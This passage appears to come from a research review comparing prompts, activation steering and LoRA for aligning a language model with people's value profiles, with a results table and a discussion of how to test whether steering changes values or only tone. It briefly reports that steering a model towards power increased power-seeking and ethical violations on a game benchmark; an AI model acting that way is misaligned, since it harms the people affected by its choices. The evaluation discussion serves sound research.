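The part that the two vectors shared is a better candidate for the value itself, because it grouped the values much as Schwartz's theory predicts and the difference between the vectors did not. Han and colleagues also tested their vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that scores a player's choices. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. These results are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because the scores depend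 on the model's actions.

### Prompts, vectors and trained weights compared

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 people in the United States and had Llama 3.1 8B give advice on dilemmas that set values against each other. For each person and dilemma, the program multiplied each value's importance to the person, relative to that person's average, by its relevance to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1), then targeted the two values with the highest products.

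A value match of 1 means that the relevant values ranked in the same order in an answer as they did for the person. GPT-4o-mini rated the values in the answers, and GPT-4o graded the answers' reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Method | Value match | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
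| Prompt with the target values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and target prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA and target prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Activation steering alone matched people's values slightly less well than the target prompt did, and its reasoning scored lower. The prompt had an advantage because it could also list relevant values that the person cared less about. Combining the two gave a much better match than either alone, so the vectors added something the prompt didn't supply, but reasoning scores fell further.

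All the methods worked least well on power, achievement and other self-enhancement values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If so, a vector's effect depends on which values training has already favoured, and the same steering strength won't work equally well for every user.

Human raters noticed a smaller change than these scores might suggest. On a scale of 1 to 6, they rated the target values 4.62 with the target prompt and 4.44 with no personalisation. Their ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.48. They did not rate values in answers from activation steering or LoRA, so those results depend on the judge model. The judge may also have been too harsh on reasoning. For LoRA with the target prompt, people rated the reasoning 3.88 on average, while GPT-4o rated it 3.41.

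There seems to be little work on learned prefixes that make a model express a chosen value. *Fine-tuning vs Prompting, Can Language Models Understand Human Values?* (Sun, 2024) used prompt tuning, but to identify the values behind written arguments. A prefix could be trained on the same pairs of answers as a steering vector, which would allow a fair comparison.

### What would count against activations

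Adding a vector can make a model's answers more benevolent even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to produce benevolent answers. A vector for kind words, agreement or obedience could have the same effect. A further test is to remove the vector's direction from the activations. If the model behaves just as benevolently without it, the model doesn't depend on that direction for benevolence.

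The case that activations give a more direct hold on values would weaken if a prompt with the same information regularly changed behaviour as much as steering did, with no greater loss of quality. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results already suggest this for steering on its own. The case would also weaken if pushing one value usually changed unrelated values as much as the target, as happened with VIAS. Changes in related values on Schwartz's circle weaken it less, because those values also go together in people.

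The strongest evidence against a more direct hold on values would be steering that changes what a model says but not what it does. Suppose an agent handles refunds and a customer has overpaid without noticing. If steering towards benevolence makes the agent's messages warmer but doesn't make it return the money more often, the vector has changed the agent's tone but not its values. A judge that reads only the messages would count this as a success, so the test has to measure how often the agent returns the money.
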